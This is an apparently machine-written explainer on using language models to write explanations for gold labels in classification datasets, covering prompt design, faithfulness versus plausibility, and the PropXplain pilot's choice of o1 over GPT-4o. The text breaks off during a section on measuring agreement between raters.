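# Using reasoning models to write explanations for gold labels, and when weaker models suffice

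## What is a gold-label explanation, and why have a model write it?

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, and researchers train and test classifiers on datasets in which every text has a label. A gold-label explanation is a short passage in ordinary language that gives a reason why one of those labels fits its text. Many papers call this explanation a rationale. For example, suppose a dataset of news sentences labels "The corrupt elites are destroying everything we hold dear" as "propagandistic". An explanation might be: "The sentence accuses unnamed 'elites' of ruining everything its readers value and offers no evidence for the charge. Loaded words such as 'corrupt' and 'destroying' stir up fear and anger in place of an argument."

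A gold label is the one its dataset treats as correct, usually because several people settled on it. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for about 48,000 Arabic and English news sentences and social media posts. For the English articles, at least two annotators independently marked each stretch of text that used one of 23 propaganda techniques, and an expert then resolved their disagreements. A sentence counts as propagandistic if it contains at least one marked stretch. The annotators' marks often differed from the final ones, with an agreement of 0.535 for English on a measure where 1 is perfect. The dataset records the label, the marked stretches and the names of the techniques, but not the annotators' reasons in their own words. Many classification datasets contain only the text and its label.

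A language model, called the explainer model, wrote the reasons afterwards. In ProBel it was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text, its reasoning trace, before it answers. Providers often hide or summarise the trace. The explanation in the dataset is part of the model's answer, not an excerpt from its trace, and averages 50 words in Arabic and 56 in English.

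The choice of o1 goes back to Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025), who chose it for *Reasoning About Persuasion* after a small pilot study. Other researchers have used a weaker model, loosely meaning one that is smaller, older or does not reason before answering. In *MemeIntel*, Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025) had no access to o1, so they used GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning trace, to write explanations for labelled memes.

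### Where the label comes from

A label and its explanation can be produced in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the finished texts look alike. In the formulas below, *i* is the item, *l* is the label and *e* is the explanation. A model that explains before predicting writes *e* from the item and then chooses *l* from both, so the pair has probability p(e | i) · p(l | i, e). For a model that predicts before explaining, the probability is p(l | i) · p(e | i, l). Both methods produce a self-explanation, in which the model explains its own prediction. In the third method, the researcher puts the gold label in the prompt and the model writes only the explanation, with probability p(e | i, l). The result is a label-conditioned explanation, in which the model explains a label that somebody else chose.

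Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried all three in *e-SNLI*. Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and its label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The team had crowdworkers explain the labels from outside, by showing them each pair with its gold label and asking why the label held.

They then trained two kinds of model on the results. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier picks the label, and a separate component writes an explanation that begins with that label. The classifier doesn't use the explanation, and its accuracy was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same architecture without explanations. The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test items correctly, and the authors judged about 35% of the explanations for those 80 to be correct.

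ExplainThenPredict reverses the order. One network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a second network sees only that explanation when it picks the label, so the label depends on the explanation. Label accuracy fell to 81.59%, while the share of correct explanations rose to about 50%, and to 64% with an attention mechanism. The change in order may not account for all of that rise, because the authors selected PredictAndExplain for label accuracy and ExplainThenPredict for the quality of its text.

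That design works only if the explanation points to one label, but an explanation can fit more than one. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

*MemeIntel* defines separate tasks for the explainer and the student. The explainer receives an item and its label and returns an explanation, written f(i, l) = e. The student, a smaller model trained on the labels and these explanations, must then produce both from the item alone, written g(i) = (l, e). Kmainasi and colleagues used memes as the items and GPT-4o as the explainer, and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was one of the candidate students. The student therefore learns to imitate explanations from a model that was given the label, but must write its own without being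 given it.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) uses the sentence about corrupt elites to demonstrate the student model trained on ProBel, which implements g. The output begins with "Label: true", meaning propagandistic, followed by an explanation about a sweeping, emotive accusation. Language models write from left to right, so the label is fixed before the explanation begins. The function f explains a label it is given, while the student predicts a label and then explains it. Neither uses the visible explanation to work out the label.

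### From crowdworkers to models

People can write these explanations, but good ones are slow and expensive to collect. For e-SNLI, 6,325 crowdworkers wrote at least one explanation for each of 570,000 sentence pairs. The collection software made them highlight the decisive words first and blocked answers that merely copied a sentence. Still, 11% of the explanations followed empty templates of the form "Just because X doesn't mean Y", and the team had to collect those again. From a hand-checked sample, Camburu and colleagues estimated the final error rate at 9.62% overall and almost 20% for entailment, where workers tended to give one reason when several were needed. A later crowdsourced collection, CoS-E, was worse. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that the misspelt sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times in CoS-E.

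Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, used GPT-3 to write explanations and people to judge them. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by a new item with its gold label. They supplied the label because, in pilot studies, raters who disagreed with a predicted label also rated its explanation lower.

The worked examples mattered a lot. GPT-3 reproduced the line about rivers and valleys when its examples came from CoS-E. When the researchers wrote the examples themselves, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation in 79% of comparisons and CoS-E's in 7%, though CoS-E's explanations are poor and so easy to beat. Raters slightly preferred the human explanations in e-SNLI to GPT-3's, 50% to 41%.

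Still, all three raters accepted GPT-3's most probable explanation for only 46% of commonsense questions and 32% of sentence pairs. When the researchers drew four more candidates per item, at least one of the five satisfied all three raters for 80% of the questions and 51% of the sentence pairs. They then trained a smaller model on the raters' accept-or-reject votes to pick the best candidate. On the commonsense questions, all three raters accepted its choice 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the candidate GPT-3 rated most probable. Voting yes or no takes less work than writing a sentence, and researchers can compare and pool several people's votes on the same text.

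STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) used label-conditioned text for a different purpose, to teach a model to reason. Zelikman and colleagues prompted the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to write reasoning and then an answer for every question in a dataset, and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning towards it, a step they call rationalization. They then removed the hint from the stored example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint", fine-tuned the original model on both sets of reasoning, and repeated the process.

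In the notation above, rationalization replaces p(e | i) with p(e | i, l), which lets the model learn from questions it cannot yet solve. On commonsense questions, accuracy was 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR without rationalization, and 72.5% with STaR including rationalization. On grade-school mathematics, rationalization made almost no difference (10.1% without it, 10.7% with it).

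The model could also follow the hint even when its reasoning supported a different answer. In a variant where some training examples kept their hints, one question asked where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the gold answer was "train station". The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, but concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station". Despite this problem, *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as the main iterative baseline in its experiments.

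### What people do with the explanations

Researchers most commonly use model-written explanations to train a student model, as in *MemeIntel* and ProBel. They often use the same explanations as references too. They score a student's explanation of a test item by its similarity to the explainer's, so o1's wording becomes the standard for other models. Kmainasi and colleagues note in ProBel that such scores do not show whether an explanation reflects the student's own decision process.

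Explanations can also be used as examples in a prompt, without any training. In *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 charts of financial, traffic and power data along with what happened next, and had it list observations and what each implied. The gold label is a recorded outcome, such as whether the S&P 500 rose by more than 1% the next day, so annotators didn't have to agree on it. For a new chart, the system retrieves the five most relevant explanations and adds them to the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker in the sense that it is smaller and older.

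On the financial data, this gave an F1 score (a classification measure, here out of 100) of 69.8, against 62.5 when the same model got ordinary examples. GPT-5 alone reached 66.5 with a different prompting method, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge passing into the prompt. The score dropped from 69.8 to 64.9 when the researchers included the outcomes with the explanations. Liu and colleagues describe their texts as guides to reasoning "rather than post-hoc explanations", which fits how the texts are used, although GPT-5 wrote them all after seeing the outcomes.

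Finally, some explanations are meant for people, such as a moderator deciding whether to remove a post or a reader wondering why a system flagged a sentence. Hasanain and colleagues hope that explanations will improve media literacy and increase users' trust in a system's predictions. A student model can learn from text that only draws attention to the right words, but a reader wants to know what actually led the system to flag the sentence.

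### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers call these two demands plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation as support for the label. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reports the process that produced the decision.

One of the sentence pairs that Wiegreffe and colleagues gave to GPT-3 shows how the two can differ. The premise is "A dog carries an object in the snow", the hypothesis is "A dog is asleep in its dog house", and the gold label is contradiction. GPT-3's explanation was "A dog cannot carry something while asleep", which is short, true and relevant. A classifier could also label the pair a contradiction because of the word "asleep", while ignoring the premise.

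Such a classifier is quite possible. Words like "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses in this dataset, and when Camburu and colleagues trained a model on hypotheses alone, it labelled 66 of 100 test items correctly. GPT-3's sentence would be just as plausible if it were attached to that classifier's output, but it would be a false account of how the classifier reached its label, because the classifier did not use the information about what the dog was carrying.

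A reader can judge an explanation's plausibility from the item, the label and the explanation itself. Judging its faithfulness also requires evidence of how the label was chosen, and the explainer model never observed the reasoning of the annotators who chose the gold label. GPT-3 could explain answers it had not chosen about as well as those it had, which led Wiegreffe and colleagues to advise against using its explanations in deployed systems.

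*MemeIntel* uses the word "faithfulness" in a different sense. Its raters scored from 1 to 5 how accurately an explanation "reflects the reasoning behind the assigned label", and they had only the meme, the label and the explanation. The average scores for faithfulness and plausibility were 4.64 and 4.69 for Arabic explanations of Arabic memes, 3.91 and 3.81 for English explanations of Arabic memes, and 4.01 and 4.04 for the hateful memes. The two scores differ by at most 0.1 points, as one would expect if the raters were answering nearly the same question twice.

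## How is a model prompted to explain a label it was given?

The prompt for a label-conditioned explanation has to contain the item and its gold label, and it usually contains several other things too. Here is a full prompt for an invented comment on a plan to build a cycle lane:

> These are residents' comments on a plan to build a cycle lane on the High Street. Each comment has a label for the writer's stance on the plan. Explain why the label fits the comment.
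>
> Comment: "Lovely. Twelve cyclists get a whole lane and the rest of us get to sit in traffic."
>
> Label: against
>
> Definitions: "For" means the writer wants the lane built. "Against" means the writer does not want it built, whether they say so openly or through mockery. "Neutral" means the writer takes no side.
>
> Words the annotators marked: "Twelve cyclists get a whole lane"
>
> Write at most 50 words, in English. Point to words in the comment and say what they imply. Do not repeat the label or mention that you were given one.

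A good answer might be: "'Lovely' is sarcastic, since a complaint follows it. The writer contrasts the 'twelve cyclists' who would gain a lane with 'the rest of us' who would sit in traffic, and clearly thinks the trade is unfair."

### What each part does

The task description establishes what the labels are about, here a stance on a plan. The item comes next, followed by the gold label, so the model doesn't have to work out the stance itself. The definitions specify what each label means in this dataset. Without them, a model could interpret "against" as covering any annoyed comment, including one by somebody who wants the lane but dislikes its route.

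Researchers can give the model marked words only if annotators recorded them, as they did for the propaganda techniques in ProBel. The marks show which words the annotators thought important, but not how they interpreted those words.

A length limit keeps explanations cheap to generate and easy to compare, and short explanations may be enough for training. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) cut finished explanations off at lengths from 0 to 150 words before training models on them, and found that 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full text. Those explanations tended to open with a summary, so the result may not hold for explanations written to a length limit.

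A length limit in the prompt also differs from a cap in the software, which stops the model even if it hasn't finished. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had to discard 37 outputs from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that a cap of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) had cut short.

The output language matters most when the item is in a different language from the one its readers use, as with the English explanations of Arabic memes in *MemeIntel*. Even when the languages match, models occasionally slip into another one. Zuo and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English but found Chinese text in six explanations from a small Qwen model.

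The last rule guards against label leakage, where the explanation reveals the label without giving evidence for it. The table gives invented examples of what a model might write when some of these parts are missing.

| Part removed | Possible output | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | "The writer thinks it is lovely that cyclists will get their own lane." | The model misses the sarcasm and explains "for". |
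| Task description and definitions | "The writer dislikes cyclists and is fed up with traffic." | This explains a mood, not a stance on the plan. |
| Marked words | "'Lovely' is sarcastic, because nobody enjoys sitting in traffic." | This is true, but omits the complaint that the annotators marked. |
| Length limit | A long paragraph that paraphrases the comment, discusses every phrase and then sums up | The reason is there, but hard to find. |
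| Rule against restating | "The label is 'against' because the writer is clearly against the lane." | There is no evidence in it. |

A strong current model would probably catch this sarcasm without the gold label. The label matters more on items the model would otherwise get wrong.

### An experiment with the parts

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested several of these parts while building a large Chinese collection of explanations. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, wrote the explanations. They started with a prompt containing only the instructions and the item, then added the gold label, and then either eight worked examples or criteria for each label.

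Two annotators scored a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 on conciseness, comprehensiveness, logical coherence, faithfulness and diversity. The sample covered sentiment, paraphrase, stance and reading comprehension. Its size is given as 100 explanations in the paper's main text but 50 in the appendix, and both are small.

Adding the label improved the explanations markedly. In one example, the task was to decide whether "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" are the same question. Without the label, Hunyuan-turbo covered the word order and the askers' shared intention in a single step. With the label "matched", it covered the wording and the intention in separate steps, then drew its conclusion from both. Shi and colleagues suggest that the label lets the model focus on explaining the answer because the model no longer has to find it too.

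Some of the gain follows from the definition of faithfulness. An explanation counts as faithful if it accurately reflects the input text and the final label, and it need not report how anyone reached that label. A model that isn't given the label will sometimes justify a different one and lose points for faithfulness, however good its justification is.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used a different measure, which was how much explained examples in a prompt helped with answering new questions. They chose examples that a model had previously got wrong and had the same model write the explanations. The examples were on average more useful when the model explained the gold label than when it explained its own wrong answer and so argued for a mistake.

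Worked examples did less well in Shi and colleagues' experiment. They made the explanations more comprehensive, but also longer and more alike, because Hunyuan-turbo copied the examples' format. With eight examples in the prompt, it used five steps, each with its own heading, to show that the two questions about lilies are the same.

In 2021, GPT-3's explanations depended heavily on the examples it was shown. Newer models are trained to follow instructions and can write a decent explanation from a description alone. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) compared prompts with and without examples for four newer models on two datasets, and the examples made no significant difference on automatic measures of quality.

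Adding criteria for each label to the prompt made the explanations more comprehensive and faithful. One criterion for "matched" was that an answer to one question would also answer the other, and Hunyuan-turbo checked this in the lilies example. However, the model tended to go through the criteria point by point, which made the explanations longer and more uniform. Shi and colleagues chose prompts that gave the gold label without worked examples, and added criteria to only 20% of them.

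*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) also found that definitions helped models that had to choose the label themselves. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, definitions combined with examples raised the score for explanation quality sixfold. Explanations often improved without any gain in classification accuracy, but that accuracy hardly matters when the model is already given the label.

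### When the label is wrong

Shi and colleagues also gave Hunyuan-turbo the lily questions with the label "unmatched". It wrote that both questions ask for the meaning of the word, but that "a more explicit expression might be required in certain specific contexts", and concluded that they do not match. The annotators found such text redundant and incoherent.

In this case a reader can tell that something is wrong because the label is absurd. But a label that is only slightly wrong may well get a smooth explanation, and models seldom refuse to write one. Zuo and colleagues asked four models, all without a reasoning trace, to explain each of three possible labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) for 500 sentence pairs. They told the models that they could abstain if a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair, and the fourth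 explained an average of 2.87. Four human experts, who explained only the labels they had chosen, together covered an average of 1.76 labels per pair.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 generated 17 objections, such as "there are no explanations for why the statement is true". Zuo and colleagues filtered these out because they weren't explanations.

Each model then scored how well its explanations supported their labels, from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when the model saw one explanation at a time, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when it saw all of its explanations for the pair together. A model given only the gold label is in the same position as one that sees a single explanation, because it has nothing to compare that explanation with. Asking for explanations of the other labels too takes more computation, but it gives the model or a human checker a chance to notice that another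 label fits better.

Shi and colleagues tried to remove wrong labels before generating anything. Three commercial models labelled each item, and the team kept the items where the majority agreed with the dataset's label. This filter alone would have favoured items that models find easy, so annotators also examined samples of the rest. Where more than half of the original labels in a sample were right, the team recovered some of the rejected items after checking them by hand.

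They filtered the explanations too. They prompted Hunyuan-turbo to end with its own answer and discarded any explanation whose answer differed from the gold label. They also dropped any explanation that, combined with its label, was 1,024 tokens or longer. Annotators rewrote passages with phrases such as "supports the given label", which revealed that the model had been given the answer. Such phrases appeared in about 50 of every 10,000 explanations.

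The finished collection has 252,507 explanations from 34 datasets. The filters make it tidier, but they also remove cases where the explainer's output contradicted the label, and some of those outputs may have been correct. A team looking for errors in its dataset should keep those cases for review.

### Two variants of the prompt

In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a stricter prompt. They turned seven language tasks into yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer is correct, and gave each question and its gold label to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to justify the label in two to five sentences without using "yes", "no", "true", "false" or any synonym. It then ended the explanation with a marker and put the answer on a separate line, so that software could easily split the two.

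The ban removes the most obvious leakage, but an explanation can follow it and still reveal the label. "The passage states the opposite" contains no forbidden word, yet it shows that the answer is no. This counts as leakage if the explanation doesn't also cite what the passage states, which a list of banned words can't check. Xu and colleagues did not compare their prompt with one that lacked the ban, so its effect on the explanations is unknown. Their classifier reads only the item, so leaked labels could not have given it the answer directly.

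Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, used a prompt that gives a model two sentences and a label and asks it to "list all possible explanations" for why the label holds, without introductory phrases. They wanted variety, reasoning that people often agree on a label for different reasons, which a single explanation would hide. Zuo and colleagues later adapted this prompt for their own experiment.

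Chen and colleagues then chose explanations from the list to match the annotators' votes. If two annotators had picked entailment, the researchers kept two explanations of entailment, either the first two or the longest two. Whether they kept the first or the longest made little difference.

They used the explanations to help models estimate how 100 people would divide their votes among the three labels. Without explanations, GPT-4o's estimates were 0.265 away from the real votes, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The distance fell to 0.187 when GPT-4o was given explanations by people, and to 0.192 when it was given its own explanations of the same human labels. So the generated lists did nearly as well as human explanations, at least for this purpose. The lists would be less convenient for a dataset that needs one short explanation per item, because somebody would have to choose which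 reason to keep.

### Using the label to choose the explanation

In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) keep the gold label out of the prompt. Their method, ReCoT, has a model reason first, then uses the gold labels to decide which reasoning to keep. They object that explanations written after the fact, like those of Hasanain and colleagues, play no part in detecting propaganda.

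The prompt names one propaganda technique and asks the model, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, to reason step by step about whether a news article uses it. The model then copies out the passages that use the technique. The score measures how well these passages overlap with the gold labels, which are the passages that annotators marked. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the average share of each predicted passage that matches its closest gold passage) and recall (the average share of each gold passage that matches its closest prediction).

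Over 25 rounds, the model tries each article again with reasoning from two other articles as examples. A new attempt replaces the old one only if it scores higher, and improved reasoning is more likely to serve as an example later. In the earlier notation, the model always samples from p(e | i) and is not given *l*, so the label affects the result only through selection.

Readers preferred the refined texts. Eleven evaluators rated clarity as good in 15% of the initial texts and 67% of the final ones. Nine experts, who had also annotated the dataset, rated how well the texts kept to the technique in question, and gave a rating of good to none of the initial texts and 83% of the final ones. The raters didn't know which stage a text came from, but the evaluation covered only 20 texts from each stage.

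A higher score does not guarantee a better argument. One article attacks a woman for shouting political slogans while the country was applauding its health workers. It uses a straw man, which means misrepresenting an opponent's view to make it easier to attack. The initial text scored 0.08, even though it explained the misrepresentation by noting that the article treats any dissent during a crisis as wrong. The refined text scored 0.71 because it picked a passage closer to the annotators' choice. However, it says the passage "could be interpreted as a Straw Man" under a certain condition, then concludes that propaganda is present without establishing whether that condition holds.

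For new articles, which have no gold passages, the refined texts serve as examples in the prompt. With three examples, the Mistral model averaged 0.364 on the Indian news articles that Afroz and colleagues had annotated, compared with 0.285 for ordinary step-by-step prompting. On an older and more varied benchmark, the same method scored lower than ordinary prompting (0.155 compared with 0.186). Afroz and colleagues think this was because the examples were about unrelated events.

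### What changes with a reasoning model

A reasoning model can take the same prompt, but it writes a trace before the explanation. The trace may include other possible labels, doubts about the given label, or several wordings tried to stay under the length limit. The reader usually gets only the final explanation, which may omit these doubts, so it is worth asking for them explicitly, for example in a separate line indicating whether the item supports the label.

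Xu and colleagues' instruction to think step by step is also less useful for a reasoning model, which does so anyway. It may only make the visible explanation longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, so the passage headed "Reasoning" in their format is not its reasoning trace.

Providers generally let users control how much a model reasons, through an effort level or a token budget. More reasoning takes longer and costs more, even if the explanation stays at 50 words, because the model generates more hidden reasoning tokens and users normally pay for them. Some providers also count these tokens towards the output cap, so a model can reach a cap well above 50 words before it starts writing the explanation.

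## What did the PropXplain pilot study compare, and what did it show?

In a pilot study for *PropXplain*, the published version of *Reasoning About Persuasion*, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations written by OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. They judged o1's explanations better on average and used o1 for the whole dataset. They describe the comparison in two sentences and give no numbers.

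The PropXplain team needed explanations for 21,097 Arabic items and 6,015 English items. The Arabic items are about 5,700 tweets on the Israeli-Palestinian war and paragraphs from 300 news agencies. The English items are sentences from 250 news articles. For this dataset, the team reduced the annotators' marks on each item to a single label, propagandistic or not. About 64% of the Arabic items are labeled propagandistic, compared with 27% of the English ones.

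Writing 27,000 explanations by hand would have been a huge amount of work, so the team looked for a model to do it. They cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that GPT-4 explains reliably, although that study's title refers to GPT-3. Neither model reasons before it answers, so the citation supports using a language model but gives no reason to prefer o1.

### The pilot

Before the pilot, the team expected o1 to do well because OpenAI had designed it for reasoning, which they believed the task required. They ran o1 and GPT-4o with various prompts and examined samples of the explanations in both languages, using the same four criteria as in their later evaluation: informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness.

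Hasanain and colleagues do not report how many explanations they examined, how either model scored, or whether the raters knew which model had written each explanation. They also do not say whether both models explained the same items with the same prompts.

"Better on average" could therefore mean that o1 led by 0.05 points or by a whole point, or that it was well ahead in English but slightly behind in Arabic. A team deciding whether to pay more for a reasoning model would want to know which. If the raters knew which model wrote each explanation, they may have scored o1's generously, because the researchers already expected reasoning to help. The prompts could also have favoured one model if the researchers refined them on its output and then gave them to the other.

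A small trial is a sensible way to pick a tool, and o1 may well have written better explanations. But nobody outside the PropXplain team can tell how much better they were, or how likely a different sample would be to give the same result.

Without any training on the dataset, GPT-4o labelled the test items with a macro-F1 of 0.567 in Arabic and 0.630 in English. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight.) These scores are weak, but they aren't evidence about GPT-4o's explanations, because they measure how well it finds the label, which an explainer model doesn't have to do. The paper reports no such scores for o1.

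It is also unclear which version of o1 wrote the explanations. The text names only "OpenAI o1", but a footnote links to the announcement of o1-preview, an earlier release.

### The prompt

The short prompt they chose asks for one complete explanation, in under 100 words, of why "the paragraph as a whole" is or isn't propagandistic. It tells the model to be very specific to the paragraph and which language to write in. Unlike the cycle-lane prompt in the previous section, it doesn't define the labels or forbid restating them.

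For propagandistic items, o1 also explained each marked passage and its technique, and it took the techniques into account when explaining the whole item. The printed prompt has blanks only for the label and the language, so it doesn't show how o1 received the marks. The finished explanations average 48 words in Arabic and 61 in English, well under the limit.

One English item, with the gold label "not propagandistic", is a remark by someone who had asked one person after another for a half-billion-dollar bond. According to o1, the paragraph "merely conveys an individual's experience" and does not try to manipulate its audience or promote an agenda. The part about experience refers loosely to the remark, but the rest would fit almost any harmless sentence, even though o1 was instructed to be specific.

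This is hard to avoid when a label means that something is absent, because the explainer has no offending words to cite. Nearly three-quarters of the English items have that label. If the pilot sampled mostly such items, neither model would have had much chance to produce better explanations than the other.

### The ratings of o1's explanations

After o1 had explained every item, six people rated its explanations of the full test sets, 1,326 in Arabic and 922 in English. All six were native Arabic speakers who were fluent in English and had done similar work before. Three of them scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on the four criteria. They saw the item and its label along with the explanation.

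The Arabic averages ranged from 4.26 for informativeness to 4.49 for clarity, and the English averages ranged from 4.71 to 4.76. The raters mostly agreed in both languages. Hasanain and colleagues conclude that the explanations can serve as references for training and testing other models. The raters did not score the training explanations, but these came from the same procedure and are probably of similar quality.

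The scores do not show why English did better. One possible reason is the label mix, since 72% of the English test items are not propagandistic, compared with 39% of the Arabic ones. Raters may readily accept a general statement that a text contains no manipulation. They may also have been stricter about awkward phrasing in Arabic, their native language. Separate averages for each label would help distinguish these explanations, but the team doesn't report any.

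This check is much better documented than the pilot, but it does not test the choice between the models because it did not include GPT-4o's explanations. Other models could not score much higher in English, since the scale ends at 5. GPT-4o might have scored 4.0, or it might also have scored 4.7, in which case the reasoning model would have added nothing that these raters could detect.

### GPT-4o's ratings in MemeIntel

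*MemeIntel* did include a similar check of GPT-4o's explanations, and four of that paper's five authors also worked on PropXplain. Kmainasi and colleagues used GPT-4o because they had no access to o1, not because they thought memes needed less reasoning than news. To support their choice of GPT-4o, they cite the same study by Wang and colleagues that PropXplain cites. They tested prompts on several memes and kept the prompt that gave the most reasonable explanations, but they did not compare GPT-4o with another explainer.

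The table shows the average ratings from both papers.

| Explainer | Items | Language of explanation | Number rated | Faithfulness | Clarity | Plausibility | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Arabic news and tweets | Arabic | 1,326 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 4.42 | 4.26 |
| o1 | English news | English | 922 | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.71 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic memes | Arabic | 1,134 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
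| GPT-4o | Arabic memes | English | 200 | 3.91 | 4.50 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | English memes, hateful or not | English | 2,000 | 4.01 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.10 |

The numbers of rated memes come from the paper's description of its evaluation. According to that description, the evaluation covered complete test sets, except for the sample of 200. The paper's limitations section instead mentions "a small sample for each set".

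GPT-4o scored higher than o1 in Arabic and lower in English, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the models had different tasks. o1 explained written text, while GPT-4o had to interpret an image together with its caption. The English memes were also labeled for hatefulness, not propaganda.

The prompts also differed. GPT-4o's was much longer and required it to describe the image, paraphrase the words in it and explain how the two work together before writing up to 100 words on why these elements "led the human to classify" the image as they did.

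The written guidelines for raters were nearly the same in both projects, but only the meme guidelines stated that raters did not have to agree with the label. A PropXplain rater who thought a label was wrong might therefore have marked down a good explanation of it. Both teams describe six raters with similar backgrounds, but they don't say whether these were the same people. Neither project had raters compare o1's and GPT-4o's explanations of the same item.

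GPT-4o's average plausibility score for the Arabic memes was 4.69 when the explanations were in Arabic and 3.81 when they were in English. This difference of 0.88 within one model is greater than the largest difference between o1's scores for English news and GPT-4o's for English memes, which is 0.71.

A later round of ratings makes direct comparison look even less reliable. Kmainasi and colleagues had raters score 100 explanations that their student model, Llama 3.2, wrote for the English memes. The student's explanations averaged between 4.41 and 4.54, compared with 4.01 to 4.18 for GPT-4o's. Since the student had learned from GPT-4o's explanations and wasn't given the label, it would be surprising if it really wrote better ones. An easier sample or more generous raters would explain the higher scores more simply.

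### How later projects chose an explainer

In ProBel (August 2026), Kmainasi and colleagues returned to o1. They expanded the English collection from about 6,000 items to more than 25,000 and followed PropXplain's procedure to explain the new ones. To save money, they did not repeat the human evaluation for the added English data. They cite the PropXplain ratings instead, which cover 922 older explanations and none of the roughly 20,000 new ones.

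A good reason to keep the same explainer is that a dataset with two would give student models two styles to imitate. But the team did use GPT-5, a later reasoning model, to write step-by-step reasoning towards the gold labels for a separate training experiment in the same paper. They did not test whether GPT-5 would write better explanations than o1.

Two months earlier, an overlapping team had chosen GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) kept the GPT-4o explanations from MemeIntel and had GPT-4.1 write longer step-by-step reasoning for the same memes. They gave GPT-4.1 each meme with its text, its labels and the annotation guidelines, and instructed it not to copy the existing explanations.

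The team motivates this step with the strong results of commercial "reasoning-oriented models", although GPT-4.1 is not one. Raters scored 200 of GPT-4.1's texts for each dataset, with averages of 4.28 to 4.55 for the Arabic memes and 4.63 to 4.67 for the English ones. These scores can't be ranked against the earlier ones either, because they are for step-by-step reasoning, not short explanations. Across the four papers, o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all wrote text to fit gold labels, but only the PropXplain pilot compared two of them as explainers.

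Both models in that pilot are now out of date. PropXplain calls o1 "the most capable model at the time of writing", but OpenAI had already released o3 and GPT-5 by the time Hasanain and colleagues published the paper in November 2025. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, the company shut down o1-preview in July 2025. In April 2026 it announced that it would shut down o1 on October 23, about two months after ProBel came out. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

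The whole pilot can therefore no longer be rerun through OpenAI's standard service. Part of it can still be rerun for a few weeks, because o1's explanations are still in the dataset. Somebody could have GPT-4o explain the same test items before it shuts down, then ask raters to compare the two sets without knowing which model wrote each. The result would show whether the team's choice was good in 2025, but a new project would have different models to choose from.

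## How can two models' explanations be compared fairly?

In a fair comparison, both models explain the same items under the same conditions, and the researchers measure quality in a way that would reveal any difference. They can ask people to rate explanations or to choose the better of two. They can also automate the scoring by measuring similarity to a reference text, using a scorer trained on human judgments, or using a language model as the judge.

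### Ratings on a five-point scale

In a rating study, people read one explanation at a time and score it, often from 1 to 5, on criteria such as clarity and plausibility. Ratings show whether the explanations are good enough to use, and scoring each criterion separately helps locate the problem when they are not.

Ratings are less useful for ranking two strong models, because neighbouring scores mean nearly the same thing. In the PropXplain guidelines by Hasanain and colleagues, an explanation scores 4 for plausibility if it "logically supports the label and is mostly reasonable", and 5 if it gives a strong, logical justification that fully fits the label. Two careful raters could easily disagree about which score applies. If a strict rater scores one model and a generous rater scores the other, the difference between the raters will look like a difference between the models. The same people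 should therefore rate both models' explanations of the same items. Even then, the scale can't separate two models if nearly all their explanations get a 5.

Researchers usually report how closely the raters agreed. Hasanain and colleagues used an index called r*wg, which compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance the scale allows:

r*wg = 1 − S² / σ²

Here S² is the variance of the ratings for one explanation, and σ² is the variance when half the raters give the lowest score and half give the highest. On a five-point scale, σ² = (5² + 1²)/2 − ((5 + 1)/2)² = 13 − 9 = 4, so r*wg = 1 − S²/4.

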